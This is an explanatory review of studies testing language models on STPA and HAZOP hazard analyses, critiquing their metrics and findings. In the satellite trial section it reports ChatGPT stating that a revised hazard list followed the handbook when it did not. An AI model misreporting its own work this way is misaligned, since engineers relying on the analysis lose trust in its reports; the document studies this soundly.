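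Even the two matches in the first row depend on lenient scoring. ChatGPT's list of unsafe control actions included a sensor that fails to detect an obstacle, a misclassified obstacle and a delay in decision-making. Qi and colleagues matched the sensor failure and the misclassification to "no brake command", and the delay to "too late". In STPA these are causes, and none includes a command or the context that makes it dangerous. A reviewer who enforced STPA's wording rules might have accepted no matches.

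With the step-by-step questions, ChatGPT's answers were closer to proper unsafe control actions. It listed braking that is late, too strong, too weak, unnecessary or inadequate at high speed. It did not mention the brakes failing to come on at all, the most obvious way an emergency brake can be unsafe. The main text still reports that ChatGPT found everything in the baseline and more with these questions, but the appendix identifies matches for only three of the four baseline entries.

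The experts also helped in this scheme by choosing which part of ChatGPT's control structure the later questions would cover. They picked the braking part because the published analysis had concentrated on it. The control structure left out the driver and information about the surroundings.

The experts had to do much more in the duplex scheme. For the electricity system, ChatGPT described a generic arrangement of control software, smart meters and switches. The experts replaced this with a detailed account of the published system, including the requests and limits that pass between its load balancer, admission controller and appliances. ChatGPT then listed ten ways one command, "excess capacity demand", could be unsafe, including sending it too late or to the wrong area. The experts used these to write their own list.

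Qi and colleagues used Venn diagrams to compare the lists of unsafe control actions. In these diagrams, the one-off scheme found some new entries but missed part of the baseline, while the two recurring schemes found the whole baseline and added to it. Duplex collaboration added the most new entries.

A Venn diagram shows which entries two lists share, but it doesn't penalize weak ones. A longer list is also more likely to contain everything in a shorter one, and the brake baseline had only four entries. One addition on the experts' final list was a brake that activates too often, and the only consequences they gave were worn brakes and reduced performance. Whether this action belongs in a safety analysis depends on the losses the analysts defined at the start.

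### Did ChatGPT and experts outperform experts?

The first version of the preprint concludes that ChatGPT, used with care, can outperform human safety experts working alone. The journal version's abstract claims only that ChatGPT "has the potential to outperform human experts". The experiment is weak evidence for either claim.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of experts with the same extra time but no ChatGPT. The duplex team started from somebody else's finished analysis and worked through the steps again, with several rounds of review, and any second team doing that might have added entries. In the hospital comparison described earlier, the second team added about 33 failure modes to the first team's list without AI. The brake baseline was also fairly easy to improve on, because its creators had written it to compare several safety methods, and Qi and colleagues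 reproduced only some of its findings.

The experts also seem to have copied from the baselines. The first four causes they listed for braking too long or too short match the four published ones word for word, and their electricity list repeats one published unsafe control action exactly. Copying entries from a baseline would produce some of the overlap shown in the Venn diagrams. Both baselines were also public, so ChatGPT may have been trained on them.

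A better test would be to give two similar groups of experts the same number of hours to analyse an unpublished system, and let only one group use ChatGPT. Reviewers would then compare the two lists of unsafe control actions without knowing which group wrote which.

The study does support its other main conclusion, that ChatGPT was inadequate without experts. Each of ChatGPT's own three brake answers missed at least one of only four baseline entries. The one-off answer covered the missing brake command but not unnecessary braking, and the other two did the reverse. Together, though, the three answers would have covered the whole baseline, at least under the team's lenient matching. Some of the improvement that the paper credits to expert involvement might therefore have come from asking ChatGPT more than once.

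### Larger diagrams and stricter prompts

Qi and colleagues also tested whether larger control structures produced worse answers, as Diemert and Weber had found. They used a small, a medium and a large structure for each of their two systems. ChatGPT itself had drafted the three versions for the brake. For each control action, the researchers counted the correct unsafe control actions ChatGPT listed and calculated what share of the list was correct.

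Neither measure differed significantly between the three sizes. But the groups contained only 5, 19 and 30 control actions, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. From the medium to the large structures, the share of correct entries fell by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 9-point fall to a 5-point rise. A decline as steep as the heater's would probably have shown up between these two groups if the measures were comparable.

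A more complex diagram may affect the two tasks differently. To answer a yes-or-no question about the most complex heater, ChatGPT had to work out how heat and water would move through several connected parts. It could often list unsafe control actions for a command by naming the standard ways commands go wrong, which gets only slightly harder as the diagram grows.

The prompt experiment was larger, covering 38 control actions from the electricity system. The team asked about each one in three ways: with a plain question, a generic prompt and a prompt designed for STPA. In the generic prompt, they told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert, be specific and avoid redundant answers. In the STPA prompt, they named the controller, the command and the component receiving it, then asked for every type of unsafe control action, with its context and a link to the hazards.

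| Comparison | Difference in correct entries per control action | Difference in the share of entries that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt against plain question | +1.26 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| STPA prompt against plain question | −0.24 (not significant) | +0.09 |
| STPA prompt against generic prompt | −1.50 | +0.06 |

The share of correct entries was 9 percentage points higher with the STPA prompt than with the plain question, but the STPA prompt produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per control action than the generic prompt. Qi and colleagues suggest that the detailed instructions made ChatGPT more conservative. ChatGPT may instead have treated the types named in the prompt as a list to fill in, and stopped when it had an entry for each.

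Which prompt is better depends on how much harm a missed hazard could do compared with the time needed to delete a bad entry. A difference of 1.5 correct entries per control action adds up to 57 over 38 control actions, which seems a lot to give up for a tidier list. However, this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 entry to about 113, and the result was only just significant (p = 0.04). Some of the extra entries may also describe the same problem in different words, because the measure counts correct entries and not distinct hazards.

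The advantage in the share of correct entries is more certain, with an interval of 5 to 13 percentage points over the plain question. The statistical test treated the three sets of answers as separate groups, although all three covered the same 38 control actions. A paired comparison would have suited the data better and might have given narrower intervals. Qi and colleagues tried only one STPA prompt, so the result may not apply to other prompts.

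### Fifty entries at a time

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a larger share of the writing. Their main test used the *STPA Handbook*'s worked example of an aircraft's wheel brakes. GPT-4o received the control structure as an image, with eight losses, eight hazards and some sample entries. It had to write 50 unsafe control actions in one answer and 50 loss scenarios in another.

People familiar with STPA judged the shuffled entries using almost the same three codes as Diemert and Weber:

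| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 (78%) | 6 (12%) | 5 (10%) |
| Loss scenarios | 49 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

Raeisdanaei and colleagues describe these results as a high degree of accuracy. "Accuracy" here means the share of entries that the reviewers accepted as correct and useful, a form of precision. Nobody checked how many of the handbook's own unsafe control actions GPT-4o had found, or whether its 50 entries covered every command in the diagram. GPT-4o could therefore leave out a difficult command without lowering its score.

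GPT-4o was certainly a stronger model than ChatGPT, but the rise from Diemert and Weber's 35% to 78% two years later doesn't measure how much models improved, because the 35% is a share of words and the 78% is a share of whole entries. ChatGPT also had to answer every question put to it, including those about harmless commands.

The first five unsafe control actions that the paper prints vary in quality. One is "Autobrake Controller provides Brake command during takeoff roll", linked to the hazard of an aircraft leaving the runway. It follows the handbook's rules because it names the controller, the command and the situation that makes the command dangerous. Another is that the brake control unit does not engage the automatic braking mode "when required". It leaves out the situation and is linked to the wrong kind of hazard, aircraft flying too close together, which wheel brakes have no obvious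 way of causing.

The 98% for loss scenarios is much less convincing. The prompt's list of hazards mixed those of the aircraft with the handbook's examples from other systems, including a satellite, a drone and a nuclear power plant. Of GPT-4o's 50 scenarios, 22 concerned one of these unrelated hazards. One of these scenarios was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection". The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful.

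Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by noting that a loss scenario can lead to a hazard without an unsafe control action. That is true in STPA, but it doesn't make a satellite fault relevant to an aircraft's brakes. The paper's definition of incorrect entries includes those that do not pertain to the system or its environment. If the reviewers had applied this definition to the 22 scenarios, only 27 of the 50 (54%) would have counted as correct and useful.

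The prompt was partly at fault because it allowed GPT-4o to use any hazard on the list. GPT-4o did better with the unsafe control actions, which all concerned the aircraft's brakes. An unsafe control action has to begin with a command from the diagram, and this probably kept the answers on topic.

Even the scenarios about the aircraft could be shallow. Four of the first five scenarios printed in the paper concern aircraft hazards, and none of those four mentions the brakes. One is that a structural failure of the wing results in a loss of airframe integrity, which does little more than restate the hazard. In STPA, a scenario is meant to explain how control went wrong, as in the example of the Mars lander's brief touchdown signal. We therefore can't infer much from the high score about whether GPT-4o could do the part of the method that engineers find hardest.

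The paper gives no figure for agreement between the reviewers. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the handbook in training, although they found that most of its entries differed from the examples in the prompt.

In a separate test, "accuracy" meant agreement with the handbook. The team took 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five of its examples and asked the model whether each hazard should link to the loss. The published percentages convert to these counts:

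| System | Pairs | Agreed with the handbook | Links added | Links missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plant | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Aircraft | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Radiation therapy | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Military aviation | 21 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Automotive | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 75 | 66 (88%) | 9 | 0 |

The model never missed a link, so its recall was 100% for every system. This is weak evidence of skill, because a program that always answered "linked" would also have perfect recall. For military aviation, the figures imply that the model answered "linked" for all 21 pairs. It still scored 90%, because the handbook links 19 of them.

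Some of the nine added links were probably correct. In the radiation therapy example, the handbook does not link the hazard of needlessly exposing a non-patient to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient during treatment". Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that it should, and say they found several such omissions. But they looked for them only after the model and the handbook had disagreed, so a mistake that both had made would still have counted as correct.

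## Can models carry out an STPA from the beginning?

In most tests so far, people stated the hazards and drew the control structure before the model began. A model that starts from a plain description of the system has to do both itself, without a table to fill in for either step.

### Why the first steps are hard

The *STPA Handbook* has analysts write each hazard as a system, its unsafe condition, and the losses that could follow, as in "The heater delivers water above 90 °C [L-1]". The analyst has to decide where the system ends and then describe a condition of the whole system. This takes effort because drawings and manuals mostly describe parts. Martins, da Silva and colleagues note in *Improving System Safety in Aviation* that the handbook also tells analysts to avoid vague entries such as "component failure" and "unsafe state".

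Analysts usually have to find the control structure in text written for another purpose. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) set workshop participants an exercise based on a primer for engineers who respond to software outages. The participants had to identify the controlled process, controllers, control actions and feedback, then draw the diagram. A reader has to recognise, for instance, that an alert is feedback and that the engineer who receives it is a controller.

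Mistakes at this stage limit what the analyst can find in later steps. If the analyst leaves the heater's valve out of the control structure, for example, nobody will look for its unsafe control actions.

A badly stated hazard causes a different problem. If the list says "the thermometer fails", the scenario with the accurate but badly placed thermometer leads to no listed hazard, so the analyst has no reason to keep it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly argues that each AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard.

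### Two hazards in two hours

Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook and teaches at MIT, tested ChatGPT on the first step of STPA in 2024. Many people had asked him to, and he had heard of teams already using ChatGPT for STPA on safety-critical systems. He uploaded the handbook and asked ChatGPT to identify the losses and hazards for a telecommunications satellite.

ChatGPT's hazards were component failures, such as "Thermal Control System Malfunction", and none met the handbook's definition. Thomas prompted it again, repeating the required wording and specifying that the system was the satellite. One of the new entries was "Satellite's onboard processing unit fails to execute command and control operations correctly". This entry adds the word "satellite" but still describes a component failure, although ChatGPT's output stated that the new list followed the guidelines.

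ChatGPT responded to later corrections in much the same way. It kept its first list even when Thomas told it to start over, and it made the smallest change that fitted each request. It did not fix related mistakes until he pointed them out, and it broke rules from the handbook, followed them when reminded, then broke them again. It also seemed to have combined phrases from published STPA examples, including outdated or incorrect ones. General explanations of what was wrong had little effect, while word-by-word corrections worked well but took a long time.

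After 22 prompts and about two hours, ChatGPT had two acceptable hazards, each one sentence long. Thomas compared this with what he considers typical for a motivated person who is learning STPA with an expert's help:

| | Person learning STPA | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Learning this part of the method | 20–30 minutes, once | Received the handbook as a file |
| Doing the analysis | 10–20 minutes | About 120 minutes |
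| Expert's time | 10–20 minutes | About 120 minutes |
| Rounds of expert review | 1–3 | 22 |

Thomas concludes that ChatGPT took about ten times as long as a person and needed about ten times as much of the expert's time. His figures put both ratios between 6 and 12. The gap in total staff time is smaller, because ChatGPT's two hours aren't staff time. A person and an expert together spend 20 to 40 minutes, or 40 to 70 if the person is new to the method, while the expert spends 120 minutes with ChatGPT. That is still too long for two sentences, especially as the expert had to know what a correct hazard looked like to get them.

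### Broken rules and missed dangers

Many of Thomas's objections were to breaches of the method. A failed thermal control system, like the heater's faulty thermometer, is a real problem, but STPA treats it as a cause rather than a hazard.

However, ChatGPT also missed a danger. Thomas's reference list, taken from earlier human analyses, has three hazards:

- The satellite exposes people or sensitive equipment to radiated, toxic or energetic emissions.
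- It enters an unstable or unrecoverable orbit or flight path.
- It cannot collect or return mission data.

ChatGPT ended with two hazards, so it left out at least one of these. The order of the notes on Thomas's slide suggests that it left out the first, which is the most direct threat to people.

The two kinds of error may be connected. Suppose a technician stands in front of the satellite's antenna during a ground test while the transmitter is working as designed. A list of malfunctions would not include this danger, because nothing has malfunctioned. An analyst who asks how the satellite as a whole could harm people nearby is more likely to find it.

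The trial is a useful demonstration but weak evidence about language models in general. It covered one system and only the first part of STPA. Thomas describes the model only as "the newest ChatGPT", and he used simple prompts because others had proposed working that way. The human times are typical figures, not measurements from a parallel test on the same satellite. Thomas also judged compliance with rules he had helped to write. He was therefore well qualified to spot a breach, but another engineer might have given more credit for a real danger written in the wrong format.

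The long conversation may have made things worse, since ChatGPT's rejected answers remained in its context. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* avoids this by sending every request without the earlier conversation. Thomas did not report trying a fresh chat with the corrected rules at the top, which would have been an easy way to check.

### Building on earlier steps

*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, working alone, using STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). FRAM describes a system as a set of interdependent activities and looks for ways in which ordinary variations in several of them could combine to cause trouble. Like STPA, it can explain an accident in which nothing breaks.

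ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers than Gemini and kept more closely to the requested format. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its earlier outputs. The first weakness resembles what Thomas saw with the satellite. The second is particularly damaging in STPA, where every unsafe control action has to refer back to a hazard and every hazard to a loss. A model that writes each step afresh can produce plausible lists without these links.

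Software can fix part of this second problem. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the program copies the model's losses into the request for hazards and builds the slots for unsafe control actions from the model's control structure. This keeps the analysis connected, but it also carries forward errors from the early steps. The finished analysis then goes through eight automatic checks for faults such as vague language, missing links and references to unverified standards. No check covers whether a hazard describes the whole system, so "Thermal Control System Malfunction" could probably pass.

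Martins and colleagues built a checker for roughly this purpose. They collected 1,084 losses, hazards and constraints, nearly all from presentations at MIT's STPA workshops. Specialists verified which ones followed the handbook, and some of those presented at the workshops did not. The team trained BERT, a small and much older language model, to tell valid entries from invalid ones. It correctly classified 96% of constraints, 90% of losses and 79% of hazards. Hazards may be harder to judge, though differences in the training examples could also explain the gap.

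### Training a model for the first step

Martins and colleagues also trained a model to do the first step. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on documents that describe how a planned system will operate, each paired with losses, hazards and safety constraints. The abstract reports a precision of about 80% and a recall of about 81%, but these are BERTScore values, which measure how similar the model's text is to the reference text, not what share of the hazards it identified correctly.

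The reference answers are also a problem. Only 35 of the 134 documents were real, with analyses by human experts. ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 99, along with their analyses. The team kept 20% of the documents, about 27, for testing. If they chose these at random, around 20 would have had answers written by ChatGPT or Claude. The score therefore largely measures how closely a small model can imitate those two models, which might make the mistakes that Thomas described.

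Experienced STPA analysts read some of the output and found that its hazards occasionally departed from the handbook's principles. This verdict is milder than the one Thomas gave on his first list, and training on examples may well have helped. But the paper does not report how many hazards were faulty, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

### GPT-4 and a rescue drone

*Hazard analysis in the era of AI* (Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas, 2024) came closer to a full comparison with experts. According to Martins and colleagues' summary of the design, the researchers chose ROLFER, a search and rescue drone system that a human safety team had already analysed with STPA. They discussed the system's purpose, components and operation with GPT-4 in detail, then led the model through the steps of STPA and compared its answers with the team's.

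GPT-4 helped with writing loss scenarios and safety specifications, and its questions gave the researchers a better understanding of the drone. It did worse at writing unsafe control actions and at checking the human team's results, although it could pick out duplicates among them. The researchers concluded that using it could greatly reduce the total time an analysis takes.

About half of the unsafe control actions that GPT-4 listed in this study needed expert correction, according to *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on how AI drafts can narrow the thinking of the engineers who review them. The paper gives this figure in a single sentence, without the number of entries or a definition of "correction". However, the same paragraph correctly reports the main figures of two other studies, and Martins and colleagues also name unsafe control actions as a weak point.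 The figure is therefore credible as a rough, second-hand estimate.

The figure's meaning is less clear. An expert might correct an entry because the danger isn't real, or because the entry leaves out the context that STPA requires, which could take a few seconds to fix. The figure also leaves out any unsafe control actions that the human team found and GPT-4 missed.

GPT-4 did better on loss scenarios than on unsafe control actions, although engineers find loss scenarios harder. Raeisdanaei and colleagues saw the same order with GPT-4o and the aircraft brakes. One possible reason is that an unsafe control action has to meet strict rules, while a loss scenario is a short account of what might go wrong, so a model can easily write one that is shallow but plausible enough to be hard to reject.

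### Newer models

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* also contains the most recent test of STPA from a description, in which the model has to write the losses, hazards and control structure. The developers ran the tool on a description of itself. They had already used STPA to derive eight safety principles for tools of this kind, such as keeping a log of every request to a model and treating uploaded descriptions as untrusted. They then checked how many of the eight appeared in the models' analyses.

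GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together covered three of the eight. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered all eight, as did Opus 4.8 alone. The developers conclude that the model's ability was the limiting factor.

But the instructions for both pairs included the eight principles. The Claude models may have identified the dangers from the description, or they may have been better at applying the list in the instructions. When the developers removed all such instructions, the GPT-4o pair covered an average of 4.7 principles over three runs, compared with 3.0 under the full instructions, so it could evidently find some of them unaided. Running the Claude pair without the instructions would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

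In 13 analyses of an emergency brake under the same full instructions, the principles almost never appeared, which is some evidence that the models were not simply copying them into every analysis. The scoring was crude, though, because a program looked for matching words and did not judge whether a hazard was well stated. The developers say that no practising safety engineers have scored the analyses. The trial therefore doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 would still offer a thermal control malfunction as a satellite hazard.

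### How well do human teams do?

Thomas's comparison was with a person who has an expert at hand, but many teams don't have one. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a government-funded project in which a team of talented, experienced engineers had applied STPA to an important information system for several years. The detailed results come from this one project, although the title refers to "efforts".

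The auditors scored it against J3307, the STPA standard from the engineering body SAE. They rated 70 items from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed):

| Score | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The team scored 12 out of a possible 204 points, or 6%. It used STPA's vocabulary but did not carry out most of the required activities. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training, and a plan for reviews and quality control.

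The score overstates the team's failings somewhat. SAE did not publish the standard until March 2025, so the engineers could not have followed it from the start of a project lasting several years. Some items concern evidence and planning, which a team could do badly on while still finding real hazards, and the audit does not count missed hazards. Both auditors advise on STPA, and their remedies include more training and expert facilitation.

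ChatGPT did much worse than a learner with an expert, but it might do no worse than a team without one; nobody has tested this. Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of training before a first project, far more than the 20 to 30 minutes in the satellite comparison, which covered only losses and hazards.

A team without that training would also struggle to check a model's work. Thomas warned in 2024 that most of ChatGPT's wrong answers would look reasonable to anyone who did not know STPA well. The government project had a similar problem without a chatbot. Its results were disappointing, but it was audited only by luck and because an influential insider happened to know the method.

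## How well do models fill in a HAZOP worksheet?

A HAZOP team normally starts from piping and instrumentation diagrams drawn by the plant's designers. A model doing the same job has to read these drawings correctly, but it doesn't have to define the system from scratch, as it would in STPA. If it misreads the drawings, it may write rows that seem sensible but don't match the actual plant.

### What a plant drawing demands of a model

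On a piping and instrumentation diagram, each symbol has a short code, or tag, such as P-101 for a pump. Lines between the symbols show where material flows and which instruments send signals to which valves. Reading the tags is mostly text recognition, but following the lines is harder because they cross, branch and continue on other sheets.

The lines matter because a HAZOP team follows them upstream to find causes and downstream to find consequences. Suppose the water heater has a narrow bypass pipe around its inflow valve. If the valve sticks shut, some cold water still reaches the tank, so the deviation is "less flow" rather than "no flow". A model that misses the bypass gets this row wrong. It also has no basis for inferring that water can enter the tank when the controller has closed the valve.

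Someone also has to divide the drawing into nodes. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026), a critical review, notes that a node can be a single vessel, a stretch of pipe or a control loop. The choice affects what the analysis finds, because a cause and its effect may fall in different nodes. In one of the review's examples, "less cooling flow" causes "more temperature" in a reactor. A model that analyses the cooling circuit and the reactor separately might list both deviations without connecting them.

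In *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how well Gemini 3.0 Pro could read two drawings, one of a plant that separates nitrogen from air and one of a larger system that removes sulphur from flue gas. They cut each drawing into eight image slices and compared the model's list of tags and connections with one they had made by hand.

They tried a single request, with and without a short description of the process, and a two-stage method. In the two-stage method, the model first listed the tags. A separate instance then worked out the connections from that list, the process description and a document of general design rules. Each result is an average over ten runs:

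| Drawing | Single request | Single request with description | Two stages with description and design rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen plant (38 tags, 53 connections) | 69% correct, 46 discrepancies | 71% correct, 41 discrepancies | 89% correct, 24 discrepancies |
| Flue gas system (73 tags, 101 connections) | 67% correct, 68 discrepancies | 72% correct, 60 discrepancies | 85% correct, 48 discrepancies |

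With the single request, Gemini found 86% of the nitrogen plant's tags but only 56% of its connections. The two-stage method raised these to 100% and 81%. For the flue gas system, the published figures imply that the two-stage method found about 75% of the connections.

That is still a lot of errors for a hazard analysis. Even with the better method, Gemini missed about ten of the nitrogen plant's 53 connections. The other 14 or so discrepancies must be extra tags, extra connections or connections of the wrong type, so the model could trace a deviation along a pipe that doesn't exist.

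The two-stage method also has a weakness that matters more for HAZOP than for digitizing a drawing. The instance that worked out the connections was not given the drawing, so it inferred them from the tag names and from how engineers usually arrange such equipment. If a designer had connected a relief valve's outlet to the wrong pipe, this method would tend to restore the usual connection and hide the kind of mistake a HAZOP team is meant to find.

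Models other than Gemini 3.0 Pro have shown a similar gap between finding components and understanding them. *Enginuity* (2026) tested leading models on diagrams from US military service manuals. The models located 61% to 87% of the components, but averaged only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5 on 60 expert-written questions that required reasoning about the diagrams. Gemini 3.0 Pro is no longer Google's newest model, and its successors may read drawings better.

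One way around the problem is to give the model a machine-readable version of the drawing. In *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)*, Alimin, Schulze Balhorn and colleagues (2025) store a drawing as a graph, which is a list of equipment and the links between items. Their software retrieves the parts of the graph relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, so the model doesn't have to trace lines in an image. They name HAZOP as a future use but did not test it.

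This works only if the plant's drawings are in a suitable format. Zhu and colleagues point out that many industrial drawings exist only on paper or as scanned images, so someone has to convert them first. An error in the conversion would affect every row that depends on it.

### Four models and one drawing

The most direct test of a complete HAZOP is *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* by Junseo Lee, Sunhwa Park, Sehyeon Oh and Byungchol Ma (*Safety Science*, February 2026).

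Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram and the same standard prompt. Each model wrote HAZOP worksheets running to dozens of pages, and nobody corrected them along the way. The researchers then compared the worksheets with one that experts had prepared. The main results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the expert worksheet (F1) | Above 86% for all four models |
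| Share of scenarios that were semantically valid | 19% to 37%, depending on the model |
| Most scenarios per worksheet | 34.3 (Gemini) |
| Most safeguards per deviation | 1.79 (Gemini) |
| Lowest cost per worksheet | $0.011 (Llama) |

The first two results look contradictory. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The study's F1 of 86% must measure how closely the text matches rather than how many hazards match. Only 37% of scenarios were valid, so if F1 had counted matching scenarios, precision would be at most 37%, assuming that every scenario matching the expert worksheet counted as valid. Even with perfect recall, F1 could then be no higher than 2 × 0.37 × 1 / 1.37, or 54%. BERTScore, which Martins and colleagues used, produces a text-similarity F1 and is a likely candidate, but the abstract describes the measure only as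 "similarity".

Poor analysis can still produce high similarity, because HAZOP worksheets share a fixed layout and a small vocabulary. Two rows about "high pressure" and "valve failure" will resemble each other even if one names a valve that could not cause the problem.

The validity figure is more informative, but its meaning depends on what the judges were asked to decide. A "semantically valid" scenario might be one that could really happen in the plant, or one that means the same as an entry in the expert worksheet. Under the second definition, the judges would reject any real hazard that the experts had missed, so the true share of sound scenarios would be higher than 19% to 37%. The abstract is consistent with both definitions and does not identify the judges.

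These figures also give a rough count of valid scenarios. Gemini averaged 34.3 scenarios per worksheet. At the lowest and highest validity rates, this would be:

- 34.3 × 0.19 ≈ 7 valid scenarios
- 34.3 × 0.37 ≈ 13 valid scenarios

Gemini therefore averaged between about 7 and 13 valid scenarios, along with 22 to 28 that a reviewer would have to reject. The other models wrote fewer scenarios, so none of them can have averaged more than about 13 valid ones.

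Each worksheet costs so little to generate that the main expense is the engineer's time. If checking a scenario takes three minutes, reviewing one Gemini worksheet takes about an hour and three quarters and yields 7 to 13 usable scenarios. An experienced engineer might do as well starting from a blank sheet, but Lee and colleagues did not test that.

None of these figures measures what share of the experts' scenarios the models found. Thirteen valid scenarios would be a useful start if the experts had listed 20, but a poor one if they had listed 200. The figures also come from a single drawing, and the models might have done better on a simpler or more familiar plant.

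The paper's copyright date is 2025, so the models are at least a year older than the best models available in December 2026. GPT-4o mini was also small and cheap when it was new. The result is good evidence that these four models could not do a HAZOP alone, but weak evidence about current models.

### Weak safeguards

Lee and colleagues also found that the safeguards the models suggested were heavily biased toward procedures. For the water heater, a procedural safeguard might be "check the thermometer every month", whereas the cut-out that disconnects the heating element at 80 °C is an engineered safeguard.

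A procedure can be a legitimate safeguard, but unlike the cut-out, it depends on people following it every time. A model can write "train operators" or "inspect the valve regularly" in almost any row without understanding the plant, which may be why such entries were so common. The number of safeguards is therefore a poor measure of protection, and Gemini's lead of 1.79 per deviation could reflect more advice of this kind.

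Other systems do suggest engineered safeguards. In a company demonstration that Refining India (2025) published, an "AI companion" applied the guide word "less" to a process and proposed extra flow meters, flow alarms, automatic shutdown systems and better control algorithms. The vendor chose this example and gave no count of how often the tool's suggestions were right. The suggestions are also generic, since nearly any process with a flow meter could have a second one.

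An engineer cannot judge a safeguard from its name alone. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* points out that a safeguard may look adequate on a worksheet but be bypassed, badly maintained or dependent on the equipment that has failed. For example, a high-temperature alarm that uses the heater's faulty thermometer would not sound. A careful reader might notice the shared thermometer on the drawing, but could not tell from it that the maintenance crew had disconnected the alarm last year.

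Models can struggle even to sort existing recommendations. *Evaluating the Limitations of Generative AI in the Analysis of PHA Recommendations* (2025) describes an attempt to use AI to find trends in 800 recommendations from process hazard analyses (PHAs), the wider family of studies that includes HAZOP. The AI struggled to categorise them consistently, particularly when the distinctions required expert knowledge. Sorting these recommendations was easier in one respect than writing a safeguard, because people had already decided what the plant needed.

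### Breaking the work into steps

Lee and colleagues used one standard prompt. Other researchers have divided the worksheet into smaller tasks, in the hope of getting better rows.

Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, chose a portable water production system that can be moved to wherever it is needed. They combined several prompting techniques:

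- **Multi-step prompting** gives the model one part of the analysis at a time.
- **Chain of thought** asks it to write out its reasoning before it answers.
- **Atom of thought** breaks a question into small questions that the model can answer more or less independently.
- **Few-shot examples** show it a few samples of the kind of answer it should give.

People who knew the system then reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The published abstract gives no scores for these. It concludes only that AI tools can assist with some parts of a safety assessment and that other parts still require caution. Fulford and colleagues present the model as support for the early stages of hazard identification, a more modest aim than doing the whole HAZOP.

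Coverage is the hardest of the three criteria to review because the reviewer has to think of rows the model didn't write. A long, tidy worksheet may make missing rows harder to notice. Comparing the model's worksheet with one an expert wrote beforehand would be a more reliable test.

Liang and Sin's *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* compares models and ways of dividing the work. Their multi-step process fills in deviations, causes, consequences, safeguards and recommendations, and can produce about 200 worksheet rows for one case study in 20 minutes.

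Speed is the only measured result in Liang and Sin's 2026 abstract. They relied on qualitative expert assessment because few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison, and they describe the output as a first draft for engineers to review. At three minutes per row, reviewing 200 rows would take ten hours. If the rows were no better than those in Lee and colleagues' study, the engineer would reject 126 to 162 of them. A multi-step process might do considerably better, but we can't tell from Liang and Sin's row count.

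Few industrial HAZOP worksheets are public because companies have little reason to publish detailed lists of their plants' hazards. Researchers across the field therefore have to use small or invented systems, or ask experts for a general opinion.

### A trial by a process safety company

Salus Technical, a process safety consultancy, ran one of the earlier trials. Its founder, Jamieson, describes in *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, an article for *The Chemical Engineer* from around 2023, how the company's engineers and programmers built a tool called HAZOP.AI in five days.

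The user types in a description of one node, including its equipment, chemicals and operating conditions. The tool returns relevant past incidents, questions for the team to discuss, and a partly completed HAZOP table. It draws on a database of earlier HAZOPs, incidents and good practice. It splits the work into simple steps and checks the results for accuracy separately.

The quality improved greatly as the team refined its instructions, but some errors persisted whatever the team did. The tool sometimes listed a failure that was not credible or reached a conclusion that its information could not support.

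Jamieson gives no accuracy figure for the tool. More than 150 companies signed up for a free trial and over 70 scheduled demonstrations, which shows interest in the tool but not how well it performs. Many users said they would start using it only after seeing evidence that it worked to the required standard across a range of applications. That was a reasonable condition, but the article does not provide such evidence.

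Users' main complaint was having to type in every piece of equipment, which took a long time and introduced errors. They wanted to scan their drawings, but Jamieson wrote that no technology could do this reliably and at scale. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that models had made real progress by 2026, although an engineer would still have to check the drawing line by line if the tool lost one connection in five.

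Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur (2024) reviewed 18 products, including HAZOP.AI, in *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools*. They found that HAZOP.AI became less accurate when users moved away from its supplied examples (a condensate storage tank, an offshore well test and a three-stage separator), and judged it better suited to small studies than to large projects. These findings came from demonstrations, trials and discussions with providers, so they aren't a measured error rate.

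Only two of the 18 products used AI. One of them, HAZOP Assistant from the Norwegian company Kairos Technology, relies on qualitative reasoning and models of how material and energy flow through equipment. The remaining 16 offered templates or libraries of standard deviations and causes, and left the analysis to the team. The market has probably changed a good deal since 2024.

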